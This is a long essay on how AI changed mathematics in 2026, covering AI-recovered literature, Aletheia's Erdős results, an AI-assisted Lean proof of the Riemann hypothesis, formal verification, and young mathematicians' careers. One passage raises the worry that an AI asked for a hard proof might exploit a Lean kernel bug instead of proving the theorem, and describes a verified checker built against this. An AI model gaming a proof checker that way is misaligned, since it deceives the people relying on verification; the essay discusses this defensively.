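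Matsui found that researchers who wrote alone after 2022 stayed as close to the topics of their earlier joint work as those who kept collaborating, and the range of topics in their papers was 23% narrower. On average, AI did not take them into new fields, which makes this Matsui's most telling result for He's claim. The averages cover all the sciences, so mathematicians may differ.

Author lists are an imperfect measure of how much mathematicians talk to each other. Sawin is the only author of his paper improving the unit distance result, but he thanks thirteen people for helpful conversations, and two of the questions in it came from Bloom. Online forums might capture more of this talk, but the relevant studies cover programmers and the general public. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT reduced posts on the programming site Stack Overflow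 by 15.6%. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no such drop in Reddit communities where people ask for information, and rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

There is little evidence that AI gets mathematicians talking to each other more, apart from the experience of people like Yang-Hui He. The evidence that they talk less is also weak.

### The old treatise and the Erdős problems

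The library claim has much better support. Yang-Hui He's example is a colleague's question about the monster group, an exceptional collection of about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries. The question was so technical that even experts didn't know the answer, but a language model led them to a theorem deep in an old treatise. He is sure that ordinary search tools would never have found the theorem. He doesn't identify the colleague, the question or the treatise, so nobody else can check the story.

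It is easy to believe, though, because the unit distance paper contains a similar case that anyone can check. The paper uses a simple bound on the number of classes in a field, and it credits ChatGPT with helping to find a convenient reference. The bound is on page 143 of a 1989 paper by Armand Borel and Gopal Prasad, where few people would think of looking because the title is about finiteness theorems for certain groups. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can often recognise the same fact when it is stated in different terms.

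The Erdős problems allow a larger test. Bloom marks a problem on his website as open if he knows of no solution, though one may exist. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't list as solved, and noteworthy partial results on ten more. The site listed 685 open problems at the time. Mathematicians had wasted effort on some problems that others had already solved.

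Then, in December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave all 700 open problems on the site to Aletheia, an AI agent that writes proofs and checks them (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
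| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The other nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. For five of these, Aletheia located the published solution, as He would hope. For the remaining four, it wrote its own proof, and people discovered only afterwards that one had already been published. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a Chinese selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

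The team expected checking the proofs to be the hard part, but finding out whether the results were new took longer. They counted nine new solutions at one stage, but the number kept falling as they searched further and consulted experts, and it fell again after they had published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives an earlier split of five new solutions and eight known ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They don't think any of the four remaining new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

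This is good evidence that AI can recover forgotten work, but unreliably. Aletheia missed four published solutions, and no one can know how many others both it and the people overlooked. Other lists of open problems need the same care. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) mainly used AI agents to check whether problems were still open. One problem in group theory had to be removed on a second review because the answer was already in the literature.

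### Work that AI remembers without its author

"AI will remember your work long after humans have forgotten it," Yang-Hui He told Bischoff, calling it a nice thought. But a model can retain an idea without its source, a danger Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning on the four rediscovered problems and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training, directly or through some other text. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

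The unit distance proof raised the same problem more prominently. Wood points out that OpenAI's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas. Readers would assume that a human author hadn't known about them, but they can't give a language model the same benefit of the doubt, because it has in some sense read them all. Wang thinks the model's reasoning suggests that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asks whether they expected, when they posted their papers publicly, that a company might use them to produce a headline result. Alon and colleagues supplied the missing credit by naming the three in their abstract and spending more than a page on the history of the method.

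Language models also sometimes cite papers that don't exist. These errors are fairly easy to catch, because a reader who looks up the reference won't find it. It is harder to notice when a model leaves out relevant earlier work, because only someone who already knows that work will see that it's missing.

Mathematicians are nevertheless increasingly using AI for this work. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched almost 33,000 mathematics papers for statements about AI. In March 2026, 33 papers disclosed that AI had helped with literature and references. In the first twenty days of August, 195 did, or about 4% of the papers from that period. The true numbers are probably higher, because many authors may not disclose such help. Papers in which AI contributed to the mathematics itself had slightly fewer references than those in which it only helped with tasks such as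 editing or coding, but the difference could be due to chance.

New papers are becoming easier to overlook. The number of mathematics papers on arXiv doubled in a year, even before OpenAI added hundreds in October. Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. Contaldi saw no drop in submissions in the first three weeks and doesn't expect a large one, because most of the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers. In one extreme case, SSRN, another site for unreviewed papers, removed 253 papers that a single researcher had written or co-written within a year, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts. The researcher acknowledged using AI and defended the quality of the work.

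The treatise in He's story was forgotten over decades, but many papers from 2026 may never have been read at all. Mathematicians will need AI to search these papers, partly because AI has helped write so many of them.

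## Whether a proof that no one can read is enough

When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in 2026, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, including the mathematician who released it. Yang-Hui He had told Bischoff, "I just want to know the answers." The proof gave him an answer he had long wanted, but in a form that only computers could follow.

### What the hypothesis says about primes

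The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function in its critical strip lie on the strip's middle line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version without complex numbers. If a lottery declared each whole number n "prime" with probability 1/ln n, the number of winners up to x would be close to Gauss's integral, with an error of roughly √x due to chance. Under the hypothesis, the number of actual primes up to x differs from the integral by no more than that, apart from logarithmic factors.

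Up to a billion, the lottery would typically miss by about 7,000, while the true count of primes misses by only 1,700. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out how much the hypothesis would guarantee. If it was true, then from a few thousand onwards the error would always be smaller than

√x · ln x / (8π)

This is about 26,000 at a billion. The primes up to a billion can be counted without a theorem, but the formula also covers numbers that no computer will ever reach. It has held unconditionally since November 2026.

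### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, worked on the proof with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. On 20 November he released a four-page note and an archive of Lean files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive ends in five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, so the proof supersedes the October theorem on the zero-free strip for those functions too.

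Alpöge did not publish a paper, explaining that a written version had passed 250,000 pages and that he didn't want to publish unreadable "slop". Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim did. Three days later, Alpöge admitted that the number was a "joke". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had decided he couldn't produce anything readable, so he made the text as long as he could. Even 60,000 pages would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

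The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denies that the timing was cynical and says he could not bear to wait any longer. He says he steered Claude towards the right kind of problem and Claude then far outpaced him. OpenAI had worked differently in October, when most results came from a single prompt.

### The idea behind the proof

Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x has 17 points modulo 11, where one would expect 12. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that for any elliptic curve and any prime p, this difference is at most 2√p, which is 6.6 for p = 11. The bound is the curve's own Riemann hypothesis, because it amounts to saying that the zeros of a zeta function built from the curve have real part 1/2. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove bounds of this kind:

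1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and m times over at each. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats.
3. So there are at most D/m solutions. With a clever choice of polynomial, D/m is barely above the expected number.

The method needs repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. One can detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate the number 12. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To control a sum over the primes up to X, the chain needs about √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

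Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the argument seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, an extensive set of links between number theory and symmetric functions. Much of that theory was not in Lean, which helps explain the proof's length. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools for it.

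### What a Lean check establishes

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) posed four questions for judging claims that a computer has checked a proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for Alpöge's proof and declared "full confidence" in it.

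| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent programs compared them. |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Valid. Lean's own checker and several others accepted it. |

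Only people can judge whether a formal statement has the right meaning. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Such mistakes are harder to spot when a statement depends on many definitions. The formal classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. In OpenAI's October release, about 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

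The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. Slightly reformatted, Mathlib's version is

`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2`

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The clause about 1 is a precaution, because the zeta function is infinite there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib contained this line before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to suit one.

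The seventeen million lines could still contain a misleading definition. If one file gave the name `riemannZeta` to a function that is never zero, the final theorem would be true but worthless. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Both comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

The software can also be wrong. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every logical step, and Aaronson notes that past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people wondered whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unprompted. Even so, he spent part of his leave that summer creating con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept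 a false proof. This guarantee assumes standard set theory, as most of mathematics does.

Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, and so did checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. A false proof would have had to pass all of them. Maier reports that Andrew Sutherland, who had computed the murmurations for over a billion curves, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero. So the theorem is true, as surely as anyone can know, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for the problem. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

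### Proofs that people could read first

A proof in Lean can accompany a paper that people can read. In August a Claude model wrote a paper of about 120 pages on complex structures on the six-dimensional sphere. A complex structure lets mathematicians label the points of a curved space, such as the surface of an ordinary ball, with complex numbers so that they can do calculus there. AI later translated the argument into Lean. Specialists could then study a paper of ordinary length and use Lean to settle any doubts about it.

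Fermat's Last Theorem is an even clearer case, because people had understood its proof for three decades before Claude formalized it in September. The formalization is not much shorter than the Riemann proof, yet Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it follows a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which graduate students can learn from. Millions of lines of Lean therefore don't show that people can't understand an argument, though Alpöge's proof lacked an exposition like this one.

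When a result has both a paper and a Lean proof, the two may not match. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result from September doesn't correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a paper into Lean, it may reach the same theorem by another route, perhaps avoiding a step that was wrong in the paper. Lean then verifies the theorem but not the argument people read.

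### The 940-page human draft

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, another proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared, this one written for people to read. It was *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted it in a hurry during a meeting of the society's leadership. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, called it "all human, with no AI". His Stanford colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months, and they had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before telling anyone.

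Some mathematicians were relieved to have something they could read. One who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) wanted the day's story to be about human achievement. They contrasted the draft with "proprietary tech that just plopped out something inscrutable" and suggested they would read the draft instead.

But the draft was not a proof. 羅 (2026), in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, recounts that Masullo had worked on it for twelve years, and that within about eight hours several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The mathematical physicist John Baez pointed out that Chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Masullo said the text was nowhere near ready to submit. Some of the AI agents sent to repair the gaps stopped halfway and switched to Alpöge and Claude's proof.

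For someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, the Lean files are far more useful than Masullo's draft. But Baez thinks the draft's different approach is worth understanding even if it fails, so a mathematician might reasonably spend the winter reading it. Nobody has yet followed Alpöge's proof well enough to say the same about its approach.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

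Alpöge expected others to simplify his proof massively, and they did within days. Volunteers first tried to delete everything the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The proof needed rewriting, and on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new version they had made with Claude.

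| Version | Date | Length | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | Unfinished |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Checked |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Checked |

The compact edition is less than half a percent of the original length. Alpöge's files took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that the compact edition's five theorems are identical to the originals and that six kernels accepted it. The readable edition comes with documentation and a guide to its structure.

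Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the estimate uses Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Using 60,000 instead gives about 310 pages. Neither number is reliable, because code that people have written to be short contains more mathematics per line. Still, it is no longer absurd to hope for a proof of several hundred pages.

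The best attempt so far to explain the proof is a guide by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, one of the experts Sutherland had written to about murmurations. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it covers only the zeta function. In it he tries to recast the proof in the style of classical number theory. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which he proves outright.

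The difficult part is still in the Lean files, but the guide gives a reader thirteen separate statements to think about, in language that number theorists know. It appeared two days after a proof that came without any explanation. He also works through the simplest case in full.

### Theorems that have lost their "if"

The strongest argument for Yang-Hui He's view is that the theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold. His 2024 survey put their number in the tens of thousands, while *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts it in the hundreds.

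One of them concerns the divisors of a number n. Let σ(n) be their sum, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(n) < 1.781... × n × ln ln n

for every n above 5,040. For 5,040 itself, the sum is 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. For 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 against about 39,878. Before November, there might have been another failure among numbers too large to test. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization and had a checked proof of Robin's inequality within two days. They could do this without understanding either proof in full.

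The generalized hypothesis also makes a fast test for primes reliable. Gary Miller described the test in 1976. With a later improvement, it needs fewer than a million quick calculations to prove that a 300-digit number is prime. Before November, the test was certain to be right only if the generalized hypothesis was true.

One such theorem still depends on an unproved assumption. The decimal 1/7 = 0.142857... repeats after six digits, the longest cycle that the prime 7 allows. Emil Artin conjectured that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal for 1/p has the longest possible cycle, p − 1 digits. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved this under a further generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions other than Dirichlet's. The November proof doesn't cover that generalization, though Alpöge expects to extend his method to more functions.

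There are two reasons not to overstate the gain. Yates recalls that everyone believed the hypothesis, so few people were surprised to learn it was true. Aaronson adds that the theorem on the zero-free strip already had most of the consequences for number theory. Still, mathematicians had relied for more than a century on an assumption that could have been false.

The value of knowing only whether a statement is true depends on the problem. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem would not radically change weather prediction, because engineers already know how well their calculations work. He cared about the problem mainly for what people might learn while solving it. The Riemann hypothesis had the same attraction, but thousands of theorems also depended on whether it was true.

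Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After four years, the referees of his proof could say only that they were 99% sure of it, and he later led a project to formalize it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and supports science with unparalleled reliability. For that purpose, a proof that computers can check is better than one that experts find convincing.

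### Thurston's objection

William Thurston made the classic case for the other side in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems, and that proofs are only one of the ways they do it.

He meant something specific by understanding. A mathematician can think of a derivative as the slope of a graph, as a speed, as a rule for manipulating formulas, or as the best straight-line approximation to a curve. These agree logically, but each suggests different questions and makes different mistakes easier to notice. People move between them without thinking. A formal proof may need only one definition, and someone who checked every step might still have none of these pictures.

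Thurston also discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more than a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about whether it was.

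That case shows that an explanation may not follow. For decades after 1976, nobody found a proof that a person could check by hand. But the Riemann proof may be more promising. It isn't a long list of cases, and if Tao's first impression is right, it uses some of the richest theories in mathematics. An expert who understood how those theories fit together would probably learn a great deal.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, thinks Thurston's argument has become urgent because, as the Fields medallists also believe, a new proof is no longer a reliable sign that anybody has understood something. Yates defends knowledge for its own sake with the story of Euclid, who gave a student three coins for asking what he would gain from geometry, and then threw him out. The story supports Thurston at least as much as Yang-Hui He, since the student was there to learn geometry and not just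 to hear which theorems were true.

If Thurston is right about what mathematicians' work is, the Lean proof leaves most of that work undone, though it may still have value. Yang-Hui He shares Thurston's view more than his remark to Bischoff suggests, since he has also written that an oracle is not mathematics.

### Who can hear the proof

Yang-Hui He's comparison with Bach leaves out the performers. Most listeners can't hear a fugue by looking at the score, so they need musicians who can read it and play it for them. Alpöge's Lean files were like a score that no one could perform. Alpöge himself came closest to appreciating the proof. He describes his awe at what Claude did towards the end, but admits that he has yet to master large parts of the argument.

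This objection to the comparison is fair now, but may not be for long. Bach's *St Matthew Passion* was little known until Felix Mendelssohn conducted it in 1829, nearly eighty years after Bach's death. Mathematicians can also come to understand a proof long after it is found. In his autumn essay, written before this one appeared, He notes that papers in the best journals are sometimes wrong, and says mathematicians trust a proof that compiles at least as much as the strictest peer review. By that standard, he should accept the Riemann proof as an answer and look forward to people understanding it later.

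AI will probably help to prepare it. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu relied heavily on AI for another result that came out on 20 November. They proved that a fluid without internal friction, as described by the Euler equations, can develop a singularity in finite time without any outside force. Tao calls their paper human-readable, and it also has a Lean version. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a comment that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and had got one. The commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

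The Riemann proof is a much harder test. Sernau's rewriting had a clear target, because the team could use Lean after every change to check that the proof still worked. No program can check whether a chapter helps a number theorist understand theta lifts. Lean also doesn't check the prose beside a proof, so somebody will have to read an AI's explanation critically, perhaps formalizing the doubtful steps one at a time. Tao sees one advantage over most AI proofs, in that there is a human author to ask. Alpöge has promised to study the argument, give talks about it and write it up properly. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

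## What work is left for mathematicians

Reconstructing the ideas in the Riemann proof will keep number theorists busy for years, and Yang-Hui He expects this kind of work to last. He told Bischoff that people will remain "indispensable for interpretation, context and evaluation" because they decide what is interesting and why. AI has got much further with some of these tasks than with others. He also doesn't address money, and work that needs people may still provide a living for only a few of them.

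### Choosing a problem

Yang-Hui He notes in his autumn essay that professional mathematicians prompted nearly all of the year's major results. The exception is Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price solved with ChatGPT in April. Castelvecchi reports that Price had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 12} is not. Each number n has weight 1/(n ln n), so 6, 10 and 15 together weigh about 0.16. In 1966 Erdős asked whether the total weight of a primitive set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows.

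The proof uses a random walk that starts at an enormous number and repeatedly divides by a prime power that goes into it. At each step, every available power of 2 is chosen with probability proportional to ln 2, every available power of 3 with probability proportional to ln 3, and so on. From 12, the walk divides by 3 with probability 0.44, and by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.28 each. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. With a suitable random starting point, the chance of visiting a large number a is about 1/(a ln a). The chances for all the members can't add up to more than 1, so in the limit the weights can't either.

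Price got this solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro and didn't know which problem he had solved, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. A forum thread by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, reproduces the prompt. In it, Price asked for a complete proof or disproof, forbade searching the internet and called the task a test of creativity. The model's reasoning took 80 minutes.

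Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, one of the professionals who came in afterwards, said the raw output was poor and needed an expert to make sense of it. Physics World reports that once he understood the argument, he called it a "Book Proof", meaning one elegant enough for the book in which Erdős imagined God keeping the best proofs. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), Tao says the proof offers a new way to think about large numbers, but he considers its long-term significance undecided.

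Price therefore needed an expert to read the answer but not to ask the question, which Erdős had posed and a website listed. OpenAI's October results are similar evidence, since by the company's account almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt. The Navier-Stokes solution had taken 10,000 agents, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Levent Alpöge, a public Claude model reproduced about half of the August results within a day from a generic prompt, without internet access. This test suggests that clever prompting mattered little, but it isn't evidence about finding suitable problems, because everyone knew by then that those problems were within a model's reach.

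Professional mathematicians probably prompted most of the major results because they had the best models and knew the famous problems. Their role is therefore weak evidence that AI needs them to choose problems. A company can run its model on every problem in a list, though people have posed nearly all the listed problems so far.

### Posing problems and judging them

AI can already pose modest questions. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) reported that some algorithms formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human help. Ken Ono told Physics Today that Axplorer, which the start-up Axiom Math released in March, looks for unusual examples in mathematical data. But in the autumn Yang-Hui He still knew of no major AI conjecture that passes the Birch test.

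AI can also correct the questions mathematicians ask. When a drum sounds a pure tone, parts of its skin stay still. Decades ago, Shing-Tung Yau conjectured how the size of these still parts grows with the pitch, in curved spaces of any dimension. In its October release, OpenAI proved his upper limit for smooth closed surfaces and gave counterexamples in three or more dimensions. Yau was especially surprised that the model had found in which dimensions his conjecture holds.

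He still doubts that AI can make what he calls conceptual leaps. His examples include axioms, imaginary numbers and Descartes's coordinates, which describe a point by two or three numbers and so turn curves into equations. Yau doesn't believe that AI could invent coordinates by summarising earlier geometry. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, similarly argued in August that the AI results so far were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that none had required an extensive new theory. Schneier nevertheless expects AI to develop such theories "sooner rather than later".

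The Riemann proof only partly fits that description. Claude had the decisive idea, but much of the code builds up theory that mathematicians already knew. Yau also argues that AI will level off once it has absorbed human knowledge. This is less convincing, because models now also learn from their own attempts at proofs.

The ability to judge a problem's importance is harder to test. Language models have already ranked hundreds of open problems for ProofAtlas, and they can learn such judgements from what mathematicians have written about old problems. But nobody can tell quickly whether a model or a person has recognised a fruitful new problem, because a problem usually takes years to prove fruitful.

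Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI to become at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians fairly soon. Baker also has dozens of problems in his notebooks that public models can't solve, and says he could easily think of harder ones. So there are plenty of hard problems, but they aren't necessarily interesting. For now people do most of the work of finding interesting problems, so this is the best-supported part of He's claim. But it needs relatively few people, since one good problem can occupy many solvers.

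### Checking, explaining and teaching

AI and Lean have taken over much of the checking. For OpenAI's August results, people prepared the papers together with the model, but the model converted every proof into Lean. Referees still have to check papers that have no Lean proof. Lauren Williams of Harvard told Castelvecchi that AI can write something convincing that contains a mistake and that the mistake can take a long time to find.

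Some of this work falls to students. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Several professors had sent one respondent AI proofs to check, which the respondent found insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

AI is already good at explaining a paper to one reader at a time. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton said in Heidelberg, as Musser reports, that he can understand a paper very well after asking a good model questions for five or ten minutes. Students in the survey like not having to wait for their advisor. But Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, thinks writing for a whole field depends much more on people than finding the proof does. One respondent's project had stalled for weeks because the respondent couldn't work out what the main theorem of a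 relevant AI-generated paper meant, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly.

Teaching looks safer, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities still teach in person, even though students have had excellent free lectures and texts online for years and, more recently, AI tutors. Mentoring is less secure. One respondent has often seen professors refer students who asked for human help to AI.

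### What young mathematicians expect

The survey is the best available evidence on how the change affects people at the start of their careers. Three graduate students at MIT ran it, collecting answers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and most were in the United States. The table combines percentages from two articles about the survey, Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

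| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a few months ago? | 69.9% less | 9% more |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job? | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Does AI make you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more |
| If you use AI in research, do you enjoy it? | 54.8% no | 31% yes |

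Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through colleagues and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics also didn't mention AI, so the answers may partly reflect other troubles in American science. *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after US science funding changed in early 2025, found that the share who thought they would probably stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months.

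For mathematicians, though, AI is clearly part of the reason. When asked specifically about AI, 81% said they had considered changing their plans because of it, and 8% had decided to. These are intentions, and some people will stay. But nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, and all of them before the Riemann proof.

Many respondents use AI because they are afraid of falling behind. Of those who described how they use it, 85% search the literature with it, 54% prove particular results and 13% have had it write complete proofs. Among those with a subscription, 62% pay at least part of the cost themselves, while 12% get free access from an AI company. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month. It also reports that in November OpenAI extended its offer of free access to as many as 200,000 researchers. This should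 reduce what researchers pay, but not their fear of falling behind.

The survey also asked about the future that Yang-Hui He recommends, in which mathematicians' main creative task would be "proof digestion", everything between the formal check of a proof and the community's understanding of it. DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents would not want a career in mathematics under those conditions. This is surprising at first, because respondents chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty as their favourite parts of the work, ahead of solving problems.

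One respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who walks across has never touched the rock in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Another respondent sometimes asks AI to explain an argument and finds it harder each time to work one out alone. These are only individual impressions, but they support Collas's argument that mathematicians gain their understanding by searching.

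Some young mathematicians share He's attitude. One was relaxed about AI taking over the proofs, saying, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then give it up because a machine does it better.

### First papers and first jobs

In an interview that Willison excerpts, Tao imagines large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Students traditionally begin with the technical work. One respondent's first paper extended an older student's result through simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do those calculations now, but the project taught the respondent a lot and provided a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such problems, even when ChatGPT can solve them.

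Someone else may solve the full problem with AI before a student can publish a special case. One respondent had avoided at least two projects because a model might solve them first. Others no longer discuss unfinished work or mention open questions at the end of their papers. One visiting student heard about a problem that a group had agreed to solve largely without AI, then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Yang-Hui He expected AI to get mathematicians talking to each other again, but it has made these respondents talk less about their work.

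AI also makes it harder for hiring committees to judge applicants. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it came from AI. Hiring committees used to rely on journals to learn what an author can do, so someone else would now have to assess that. One respondent asked how a future committee would know that a candidate is good if AI can replicate the candidate's papers. Established professors don't face this problem because they proved themselves before AI could do such work.

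Etingof and Gerovitch propose that committees rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. These are better evidence than a list of papers that somebody understands the subject. But they take longer to assess and leave more room for favouritism, and a quiet candidate from an unknown department might do worse than under the old system.

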